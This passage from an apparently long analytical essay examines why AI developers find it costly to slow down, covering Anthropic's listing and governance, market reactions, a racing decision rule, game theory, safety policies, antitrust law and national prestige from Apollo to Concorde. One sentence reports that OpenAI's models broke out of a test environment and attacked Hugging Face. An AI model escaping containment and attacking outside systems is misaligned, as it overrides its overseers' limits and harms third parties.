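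Investors could read that last warning as a sales pitch, which is roughly how Mowshowitz reads it. He thinks that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models build their successors, and that the company is warning in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The record sale shows that investors will buy shares in a company that talks openly about slowing down, but not that they expected it to slow down.

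OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the company's IPO in September because of safety concerns, according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and moved the plan to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

OpenAI kept looking for private money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered its targets to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) put the amount raised so far at about $11 billion.

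Altman probably wasn't using his safety argument to hide a lack of buyers. The reports of weak demand came more than two months after his announcement, and the September targets suggest that he expected plenty of interest. But the fundraising does show that OpenAI has little financial room compared with Anthropic. It made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, so even the full $20 billion would not cover another loss of that size. Like the developer in the example that runs out of money in month nine, OpenAI would find it much harder to hold back a model that customers wanted.

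### Whether Anthropic's owners could stop it from slowing down

Public shareholders have almost no power to overrule Anthropic's management. Fortune reported in October that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. It also reported that the seven founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will take over once enough founders have left.

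Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who delayed a model for safety reasons would therefore have a good answer to a shareholder who complained about lost profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this.

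All this protects the founders' freedom to decide, including to go faster. Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and it has not replaced any directors for moving too quickly. He also reads the filing as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone, which would mean deliberately limiting how fast its most capable models improve without stopping development. The company wanted the whole industry to take part.

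Voting control also does not protect the founders from suppliers and lenders. Even if they could outvote every other shareholder, the company would still owe rent on its data centres. If it ran low on cash, it would have to sell more shares, and buyers who disliked the slowdown could refuse or demand a lower price. The structure is most useful to a company that is already rich, as Anthropic was after its listing.

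### How markets reacted to talk of a slowdown

Many people expect investors to punish any AI company that slows down. AI shares fell on Monday 14 September 2026, after the heads of the leading American developers had called for slower development over the weekend. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, called the market reaction a strong incentive against slowing, even for executives who sincerely want to.

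The fall was real but very uneven. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, recorded these moves during the morning:

| Company or index | Main position in the AI build-out | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | Sell chips | Down 5 to 6 per cent |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Tracks chip companies | Down almost 6 per cent |
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | Down more than 3 per cent |
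| Amazon | Builds data centres | Down about 1.6 per cent |
| Meta | Builds data centres | Up about 1.4 per cent |
| Microsoft | Builds data centres | Up 1.6 per cent |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | Builds data centres | Up almost 2 per cent |

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 147 points that day, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Smaller companies that depend on constant data centre construction also came under pressure.

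Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split by pointing out that Nvidia's revenue is Microsoft's expense. If AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding data centres and keep earning money from the ones they had, so their cash flow would rise while chip sales fell. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which increased its cash flow because it kept using the ones it already owned.

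If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft cut their planned $730 billion of capital expenditure by a quarter, they would have over $180 billion more in cash. But Luria's prediction that they would "all stop building data centers" seems too strong, because customers who were already short of computing power would probably still want more even if new models arrived more slowly.

Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing. The Chinese developer Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend. Ives's argument explains why Meta's shares rose, but it doesn't fit well with the fall in chipmakers' shares. Companies trying to catch up would need chips, so Nvidia should have held its value.

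Other news makes the day harder to interpret. Oil rose above $108 a barrel after attacks in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5 per cent, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates hurt most shares, so they may explain much of the overall fall. They explain less of the gap between chipmakers' shares and those of their customers, although they do hurt companies whose customers borrow to build.

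Luria also pointed out that no developer had announced a halt to training. Investors were reacting to a possible slowdown, which many may have thought unlikely. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time, so that day's trading could not show how investors would treat a developer that slowed down.

A better test of that came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

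A delay on its own should slightly reduce a company's value. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and every future profit arrives six weeks late, the shares should lose about 1 per cent. A 7 per cent rise must therefore have had other causes. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break some forms of encryption with AI, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Investors may have bought the shares because they took the rumours as a sign of a very powerful model. They may also have liked the extra security work, or expected new rules to slow Anthropic's rivals. The episode at least shows that a listed developer can announce a short delay without its share price collapsing.

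### Which investors want speed

Chipmakers and their shareholders have the clearest interest in speed, because they earn much more from a new data centre than from an existing one. The same is true of companies that make memory chips or build data centres with borrowed money. Nvidia has a second reason to want speed, because it agreed to buy Anthropic shares.

Shareholders in the developers want growth, which is not always the same as speed. If investors require a 10 per cent return, delaying all future profits by six months would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion company by a little under 5 per cent, or about $70 billion. Permanently losing a tenth of those profits to a rival would cost $150 billion. Investors who reason this way could accept a delay shared by every developer but would fear one that sent customers to rivals. OpenAI's investors have more to fear from either kind of delay,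 because the company would need their money again sooner.

Large cloud companies could gain the most from restraint, since they could spend less and still collect revenue from the data centres they own. Amazon and Google have mixed interests because they also own much of Anthropic and rely on it to buy computing power. They would do best if developers improved their models more slowly but kept selling the existing ones, so that customers still used the data centres. If a slowdown left Anthropic unable to pay its bills, Amazon and Google would lose revenue from their data centres and their stakes in Anthropic would fall in value.

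## Why one company finds it costly to slow down alone

Even a developer with plenty of cash can lose by slowing down, because its rivals keep improving. Customers and researchers may leave, the company collects less usage data, and its engineers have weaker tools. The loss is smaller if the company only delays a model's release, since it can still use the model for research.

### What the company stands to lose

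Customers can leave quickly. Kedrosky (2026) calculated in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Their software sends work directly to the model, so many of them can switch by sending that work to another developer, once they have checked that their product still works.

Anthropic's third quarter may be an example. Mowshowitz puts its revenue growth at 45 per cent, down from more than 100 per cent in the previous quarter, and attributes the slower growth partly to the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus models, while OpenAI's new Astra was impressive. The evidence is only suggestive, because usage may dip in the summer, no company could keep doubling its revenue every quarter, and Anthropic was not trying to slow its AI development.

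Some customers may prefer a careful developer. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more risk-averse than consumers, which gives developers who sell to them a reason to invest in safety. It also thinks that cheap, "good enough" models might take a large share of the market. A developer would then lose less by delaying, since fewer customers would insist on the newest model, but it would also find it harder to charge high prices.

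Much of the cheap competition comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CNAS says that demand for them is considerable and that leaving the market to Chinese developers has downsides. The smaller the gap between these models and the leading ones, the sooner a developer that waits loses its advantage.

Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models are three months behind and a leading developer stands still for six months. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, they would catch up after three months and be three months ahead by the end. This probably overstates how much ground the leader would lose, because open-weight developers learn from published methods and sometimes train on the answers of stronger models, so they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. The lag is also hard to measure, because benchmark scores can make a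 model look closer to the frontier than customers find it to be.

Companies compete just as hard for researchers. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta hired several of them. People with such offers could easily leave a company that gave them fewer chips or shelved their best work. But there is little evidence that caution drives researchers away, and some have left because they thought their company was not cautious enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. A company that slowed down would probably lose some researchers and attract others.

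The loss of data from a late release is harder to measure. Developers learn from use which tasks their models fail at, and they can train on conversations if users agree. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products for this permission and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. It probably would not have risked annoying them if the data had little value. But the change did not apply to business customers, who bring in most of the revenue. Anthropic would therefore lose proportionately more sales than training data if it released a model late.

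Better research tools could matter most in the long run, because each model helps build the next. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to company figures in the Miami Herald. Nolan reported that the company also told investors its models "increasingly perform our research".

A developer that produces eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as much progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of improvement in one. Suppose a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would gain about 81-fold in a year, the same as two years of ninefold growth (9 × 9).

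Anthropic may be close to that rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's private data and found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's own figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

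If a new model speeds up research by a quarter, a developer that goes without it for six months falls behind a rival that uses it by six weeks of work at the old pace. If the model doubles the pace, the gap is six months.

Safety measures also take up computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If all of a company's research needed that much extra computing, the company would get about a sixth less research done with the same chips.

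### A decision rule

These losses can go into a simple rule. A company keeps racing if

C + S > R

where C is the commercial gain from speed, S is the gain that depends on the state's strategic case, and R is the company's own expected loss from accidents. C includes the customers, researchers, data and tools it would otherwise lose, as well as any pressure from shareholders. S includes military contracts, permits that officials grant out of fear of China, and the founders' own wish to keep a rival state from winning. R is the extra chance of an accident that comes from racing, multiplied by what the accident would cost the company.

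If governments stop believing in a disarming strike, S shrinks. Suppose it falls to zero. The company then races only if C > R, so its decision changes only when

C ≤ R < C + S

If R is below C, the company races for commercial reasons alone. If R is at least C + S, it was already going slowly. The range between these two cases has width S.

The following table uses illustrative numbers for a company worth $1.5 trillion that is deciding whether to race for the next six months. The accident considered here would destroy the company's whole value.

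| | Low accident risk | High accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| C, commercial gain from speed | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| S, gain from the strategic case | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Extra chance of the accident | 0.3 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| R, expected loss to the company | $4.5 billion | $21 billion |
| Decision with S | Race, since 22 > 4.5 | Race, since 22 > 21 |
| Decision without S | Race, since 20 > 4.5 | Slow down, since 20 < 21 |

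With these values of C and S, the strategic case affects the decision only if the extra chance of an accident is between about 1.33 and 1.47 per cent. Nobody can estimate this risk that precisely. If S were $20 billion, the range would extend to 2.67 per cent, and a change in military thinking would be much more likely to affect the decision.

S is hard to estimate because part of it consists of people's convictions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Better news about nuclear submarines would ease only some of that worry, since he also fears what such states would do with AI at home.

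R leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. Suppose the accident would cost the world $10 trillion. The company can lose at most the $1.5 trillion it is worth, so it ignores the other $8.5 trillion. If it had to count the full $10 trillion, even the low risk of 0.3 per cent would mean an expected loss of $30 billion, and it would slow down with or without S. Partly for this reason, CNAS recommends clearer liability law and a market for AI insurance. In this example, making the company pay for all the harm would affect its decision far more than removing the strategic case.

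### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

C and R also depend on what rivals do. A company loses more customers by waiting if its rival keeps going. It also gains less safety, because the rival may cause the accident anyway.

In the table below, two companies each choose whether to slow down. Each cell gives company A's payoff first and company B's second, and higher is better. A company that races while the other slows down gets *x*.

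| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| **A races** | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *x* is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Company A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A promise from B to slow down doesn't help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would keep its word. Only a penalty for racing or a reward for slowing down would change A's choice.

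If *x* is 2, this is an assurance game. Company A now prefers to slow down if B does, because 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if B races. The companies could settle on both slowing down or both racing, depending on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A slows down if *p* is more than one half.

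A weaker strategic case could turn one game into the other. Suppose *x* is 4, but 1.5 of that comes from contracts and favours that the government gives only to a company that is clearly ahead. Without them, *x* falls to 2.5, and each company would slow down if it were at least two-thirds sure that the other would too. The companies would still have to get that assurance from governments or find it themselves.

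Each additional rival makes it harder for a company to count on all of them slowing down. If it has four rivals and is 90 per cent sure that each will slow down, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent, assuming they decide independently.

Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Strictly speaking, a company that only needs assurance is in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

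The companies' own statements mostly fit that description. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had earlier told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in a company post that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and that shared rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do.

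A company's offer to stop if its rivals do is weak evidence that it would stop, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same offer. It would benefit if its rivals stopped, and would lose nothing by making the offer if it could cheat later. Accepting inspection is more convincing because it makes cheating harder. Anthropic has begun to do this by giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees.

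Both companies have also taken some costly steps alone. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. These pauses fit the decision rule if the commercial cost of a short delay is small and the risk at that moment is unusually high. They don't show that either company would accept a long delay while the other raced.

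### What the safety policies allow when a rival moves ahead

The leading developers publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and their promises depend partly on what rivals do.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

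The version of 8 July 2026 contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **If Anthropic is ahead:** it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
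- **If competitors are careful:** it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- **If a competitor finds a better safeguard:** Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments covers a close rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to. This gap matters more now that the company expects future models to meet its research threshold, which it uses to define highly capable models. Anthropic could hardly show clear evidence that OpenAI will not soon have such a model, and it would struggle to show that every competitor's safeguards are strong, so neither of the first two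 commitments would oblige it to wait.

In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before weakening them, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". A model that a rival used only internally would not trigger the clause.

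OpenAI started to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There were also early signs that Astra might reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how new safeguards were guiding the pace of the company's work. So OpenAI was willing to let safety affect its speed even while rivals continued.

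In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and made its own adoption of them depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It has since revised the framework.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors can make a slowdown easier, and is close to a written strategy for the assurance game. OpenAI's clause can make a slowdown harder because it lets the company relax its rules when another developer is careless, though the clause's conditions limit how far it can go. To apply either clause, a company has to know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

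### The antitrust obstacle

The companies could get more certainty by signing an agreement to slow down, but that might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to fix prices or restrict output without considering whether it had benefits. A deal to train smaller models or release them later could look much like a deal to restrict output, and customers who sued successfully could recover three times their losses.

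Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding by its members and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, saying that if competition endangered the public in some industry, it was up to Congress to make an exception.

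Carmakers have also faced antitrust cases for agreeing to slow down a technology. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Those agreements left the public with dirtier air, whereas an AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public. A court might therefore weigh the benefits of a slowdown more carefully, especially if the companies had agreed only on safety tests, but no company can be sure of that in advance.

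Each company may slow down on its own, and competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. Sharing information about security flaws carries much less antitrust risk than sharing launch dates. Public offers to slow down if others do are riskier, because American regulators have sometimes pursued companies for inviting competitors to collude. CNAS wants the government to publish guidance on when AI companies may coordinate on safety. Such guidance would help with shared tests and incident reports, but a binding limit on the pace of development would probably need legislation.

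### The "race to the top"

Amodei replies that competition can also reward caution. In a "race to the top", as he uses the term, one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and its rivals then adopt it because recruits, customers and journalists expect it of them. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

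Amodei argues that C in the decision rule is smaller than it looks, because a cautious company attracts some of the researchers and customers it would otherwise lose. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he doesn't name the practices that rivals copied.

The history of safety policies partly supports his view. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. But governments were asking for such policies at the time, so both companies might have written theirs without Anthropic's example. GovAI hopes that competitors will now copy the detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

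In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic justified the change by pointing to its competitors, so in this case less careful developers put pressure on a more careful one. GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, although it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will keep.

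The race to the top probably works best for practices that cost little. Publishing a risk report takes some staff time and may attract recruits. Holding back a model for six months could cost billions of dollars, and a better reputation would have to bring in many customers to make up for that.

Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and writes that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even so, a company that believes it must stay ahead to make others careful has another reason not to slow down alone.

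## National prestige as a reason to lead

A company that considers slowing down alone worries mostly about losing customers, researchers and better tools. Its government has another reason to want it to stay ahead, because a country gains prestige when others see it lead. Governments could still want that prestige after learning that AI cannot disarm a nuclear rival. But the desire for prestige would keep development fast only if they were willing to provide money, grant permits or tolerate accidents.

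### What prestige is

Scholars of international relations use "prestige" for a state's recognised standing relative to other states. *International Relations Theory and East Asian History* cites Alastair Iain Johnston, William Wohlforth and others, who define the closely related idea of status as a place in a group's hierarchy, based on qualities such as honour and deference. Because standing is relative, not every state can rank high at once. A moon landing, for example, would bring a country little prestige if forty others had already done it.

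*The Prestige Dilemma of States* (Kelly, 2009) concludes that prestige is zero-sum, so one state can gain it only if others lose it. That is true within a single ranking but too strong as a general rule, because a country that does badly in one ranking can seek prestige in another. Some small countries, for example, rank much higher in international sport than in military or economic power.

Scholars disagree about what gives a state prestige. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, calls it "the reputation for power, and military power in particular". A state whose strength others recognise can usually get its way without fighting. Gilpin thinks that states earn prestige mainly by winning wars, and that reputations lag behind changes in real strength. He accepts that Japan and West Germany regained standing through their economies, but adds that they could have turned their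 wealth into military power.

In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady compares states to people who buy luxury goods because they are expensive. Demand for these goods, which economists call Veblen goods, rises with the price even when a cheaper substitute would do the job. Gilady's examples include space programmes and weapons that a country does not need and cannot maintain.

If Gilpin is right, a government that stopped believing AI could enable a disarming strike would also expect less prestige from AI, because it would expect AI to add to its reputation for economic power but less to its reputation for military power. If Gilady is right, the prestige would last as long as other people treated AI as a measure of a country's quality, regardless of whether AI could threaten submarines.

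States have sought even nuclear weapons, the clearest case of a security technology, for reasons other than security. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan added two explanations to the usual one, that states build the bomb when a rival threatens them. Politicians, scientists and officials may want it for domestic reasons, or leaders may see it as a symbol of a modern and independent great power. France is his main example of the symbolic motive. It faced the Soviet threat and doubted American protection, but so did West Germany and other neighbours that never built a bomb. Sagan therefore gave more weight to Charles de Gaulle's belief that France had to be a great power. West Germany is an imperfect comparison, however, because it had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons and its allies would have objected strongly if it had tried.

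### How a prestige motive would show itself

A leader who wants prestige needs an audience, while one who wants military security often has good reason to keep an advance secret. The two motives therefore lead to different choices:

| | If the government wants prestige | If the government wants military security |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | It shows off every advance | It hides what a rival could copy and shows only what deters |
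| Choice of project | Whatever audiences can easily understand and rank | Whatever would be most useful in a conflict |
| Coming second by a few months | It loses most of the reward | It loses only what the rival can do in those months |
| An advance with no military use | Worth paying for if people admire it | Not worth paying for |
| After a win that everyone recognises | Spending falls | Spending continues while the threat does |

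Publicity by itself is weak evidence of a prestige motive, because a weapon can deter rivals only if they know about it. The motive is even harder to identify in AI, since companies advertise benchmark rankings and "world firsts" to win customers. Paying for an advance with no military or commercial use is much better evidence.

### Apollo

Project Apollo, which landed Americans on the moon in 1969, comes close to being a case of a country seeking to lead for prestige. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a moon landing by the end of the decade. In *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, Musgrave and Nexon (2018) use government records to work out why he did.

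Kennedy was looking for the smallest project that would convincingly show American superiority. He asked his advisers about a laboratory in space, a flight around the moon and a robotic landing. NASA replied that only a crewed landing gave a sure chance of beating the Soviet Union. The Soviets had better heavy rockets, but a crewed landing was difficult enough that America's stronger industry could make up for this.

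Two weeks before Kennedy's speech, James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, listed four possible reasons for a space project: scientific knowledge, civilian or commercial value, military value and national prestige. They wrote that the United States was behind only in prestige. They were defending a decision Kennedy had already made, so they had reason to use any argument that would help. Yet McNamara did not claim a military benefit, though a defence secretary could easily have done so.

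The administration also measured its standing abroad. In October 1961 the US Information Agency reported polls in which 78 per cent of people in Britain thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space, and only 7 per cent thought the United States was. In France the figures were 80 and 2 per cent. Budget officials grouped NASA with military and diplomatic spending. They expected NASA to commit $3.78 billion by 1963, more than foreign economic aid and over ten times as much as the State Department.

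On 21 November 1962, Kennedy secretly recorded a meeting in which he and Webb discussed whether to seek roughly $440 million more to bring the landing forward by about six months. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Webb argues for a broad lead in space science, and Kennedy replies that the other programmes can wait. "I'm not that interested in space," Kennedy says, adding that the only justification for spending so much so quickly is to overtake the Soviets after starting behind.

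Several of his remarks closely fit the prestige column of the table. He said that coming second to the moon would be "like being second any time" and that losing by six months would be very serious. He complained that nobody believed the United States was ahead, although it already had two or three times as many satellites as the Soviet Union. He also brought up a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford, supposedly the best in the world, but couldn't remember its name. He called it wonderful but said "nobody knows anything about it!"

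Kennedy did mention security. He told Webb that space would not deserve such priority "except for the defense implications", and immediately added that the Soviet Union had made it a test of the two systems. According to a transcript extract from the JFK Library (2011), he told Webb in September 1963 that they had to find a military use for the spending, because otherwise it would "look like a stunt". He was still looking for a military use two years into the programme, so he probably didn't start it for one, and security was partly a justification added to make a prestige project easier to defend.

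Other evidence also suggests that the moon program had limited military value. The government could not start spending the extra $440 million before Congress approved it without a formal finding that national security was at stake, and Kennedy's budget director doubted that he could make one. The moon rocket was far more powerful than any plausible weapon needed. The armed forces were also switching their missiles to solid fuel while NASA used liquid fuel, so they could borrow less of its technology.

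Support faded quickly. NASA's share of federal spending rose from just under 1 per cent in 1961 to about 4.4 per cent in 1966, then fell to 2.3 per cent by the year of the landing and around 1 per cent in 1975. Musgrave and Nexon put the peak for Apollo alone at 2.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the Manhattan Project.

NASA's spending began to fall three years before the first moon landing, so the victory cannot explain the whole decline. By then NASA had finished much of the expensive design work and construction, and the Vietnam War was consuming money. The lack of a successor program is better evidence that prestige mattered. President Nixon ended the landings in 1972 and kept later astronauts close to Earth. Musgrave and Nexon attribute this to the victory itself and to better relations with Moscow, which made space less important as a test of the two systems. If the government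 had wanted military or economic returns, officials would probably have complained that the returns were disappointing, but Musgrave and Nexon found no sign of that.

They find a similar pattern in fifteenth-century China. The Yongle emperor, who had taken the throne from his nephew in a civil war, sent huge fleets around the Indian Ocean to collect tribute from foreign rulers. The first carried about 26,000 soldiers. The fleets did little against the nomads who threatened his northern border, but foreign envoys at court made him look like a legitimate ruler. After he died, his successors, who had inherited the throne lawfully, sent only one more fleet. The court records are incomplete, so this case is weaker evidence than Apollo, but it suggests that a prestige project can depend heavily on one ruler's needs.

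### The supersonic airliner

The United States abandoned its supersonic airliner despite the prestige at stake. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and in June 1963, a day after Pan American World Airways took options on it, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build its own. Boeing won the contract with a design that was larger and faster than Concorde. The government paid most of the development cost because Boeing and its banks would not risk that much money.

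Nixon asked Congress to keep funding the supersonic airliner so that the United States would still lead the world in air transport. Opponents pointed to the cost, the noise of sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and many economists doubted that the aircraft would ever make money. In March 1971 the Senate followed the House in voting against further funding, by 51 to 46, and Boeing stopped work. Concorde and its Soviet rival, the Tu-144, had both flown more than two years earlier, so the United States could no longer be first and success would have brought less prestige than in 1963.

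Britain and France kept developing Concorde as its estimated cost rose from under £200 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion, and only their two national airlines bought it. Prestige was one reason for continuing, but Britain's Labour government had wanted to withdraw in 1964 and found that the treaty had no clause allowing it to. Cancelling would also have eliminated thousands of skilled jobs. Concorde shows that a project can continue after its commercial case has failed, but not how much prestige contributed to that.

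Apollo and the American supersonic airliner both depended on public money, so Congress could end either by cutting its funding. Congress can't stop frontier AI development this way, because customers and investors pay for it.

### Prestige in American AI policy

American policy documents use the language of a contest. The Trump administration called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and the introduction compares AI to the space race. It also promises economic and military benefits, and most of the plan deals with practical matters such as permits, electricity, exports and federal purchasing. A government that cared only about growth could have written much of the plan, so its title is poor evidence about motive.

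The clearest symbolic act was President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 to rename the technology. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI. Researchers usually use the term for AI far beyond human ability. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft another definition for Congress, and it exempted existing rules, contracts and grants.

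Trump had proposed the name a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation.

The order partly fits the prestige predictions, because it changes AI's image but not its capabilities. But its main audience may have been domestic. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which described the order as an effort to rebrand AI while others were calling for limits on it. On the same day Trump defended data centres, saying that communities should oppose them only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact,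 backs more data centers* (2026). A president trying to reassure voters and protect data-centre construction would have had reason to do all this even if he did not care about America's rank abroad.

The order shows that Trump likes the symbol, but it doesn't show what he would give up for it, because changing the words on government websites costs very little. Apollo is good evidence of a prestige motive because Kennedy spent billions of dollars on it and knew what else the money could buy.

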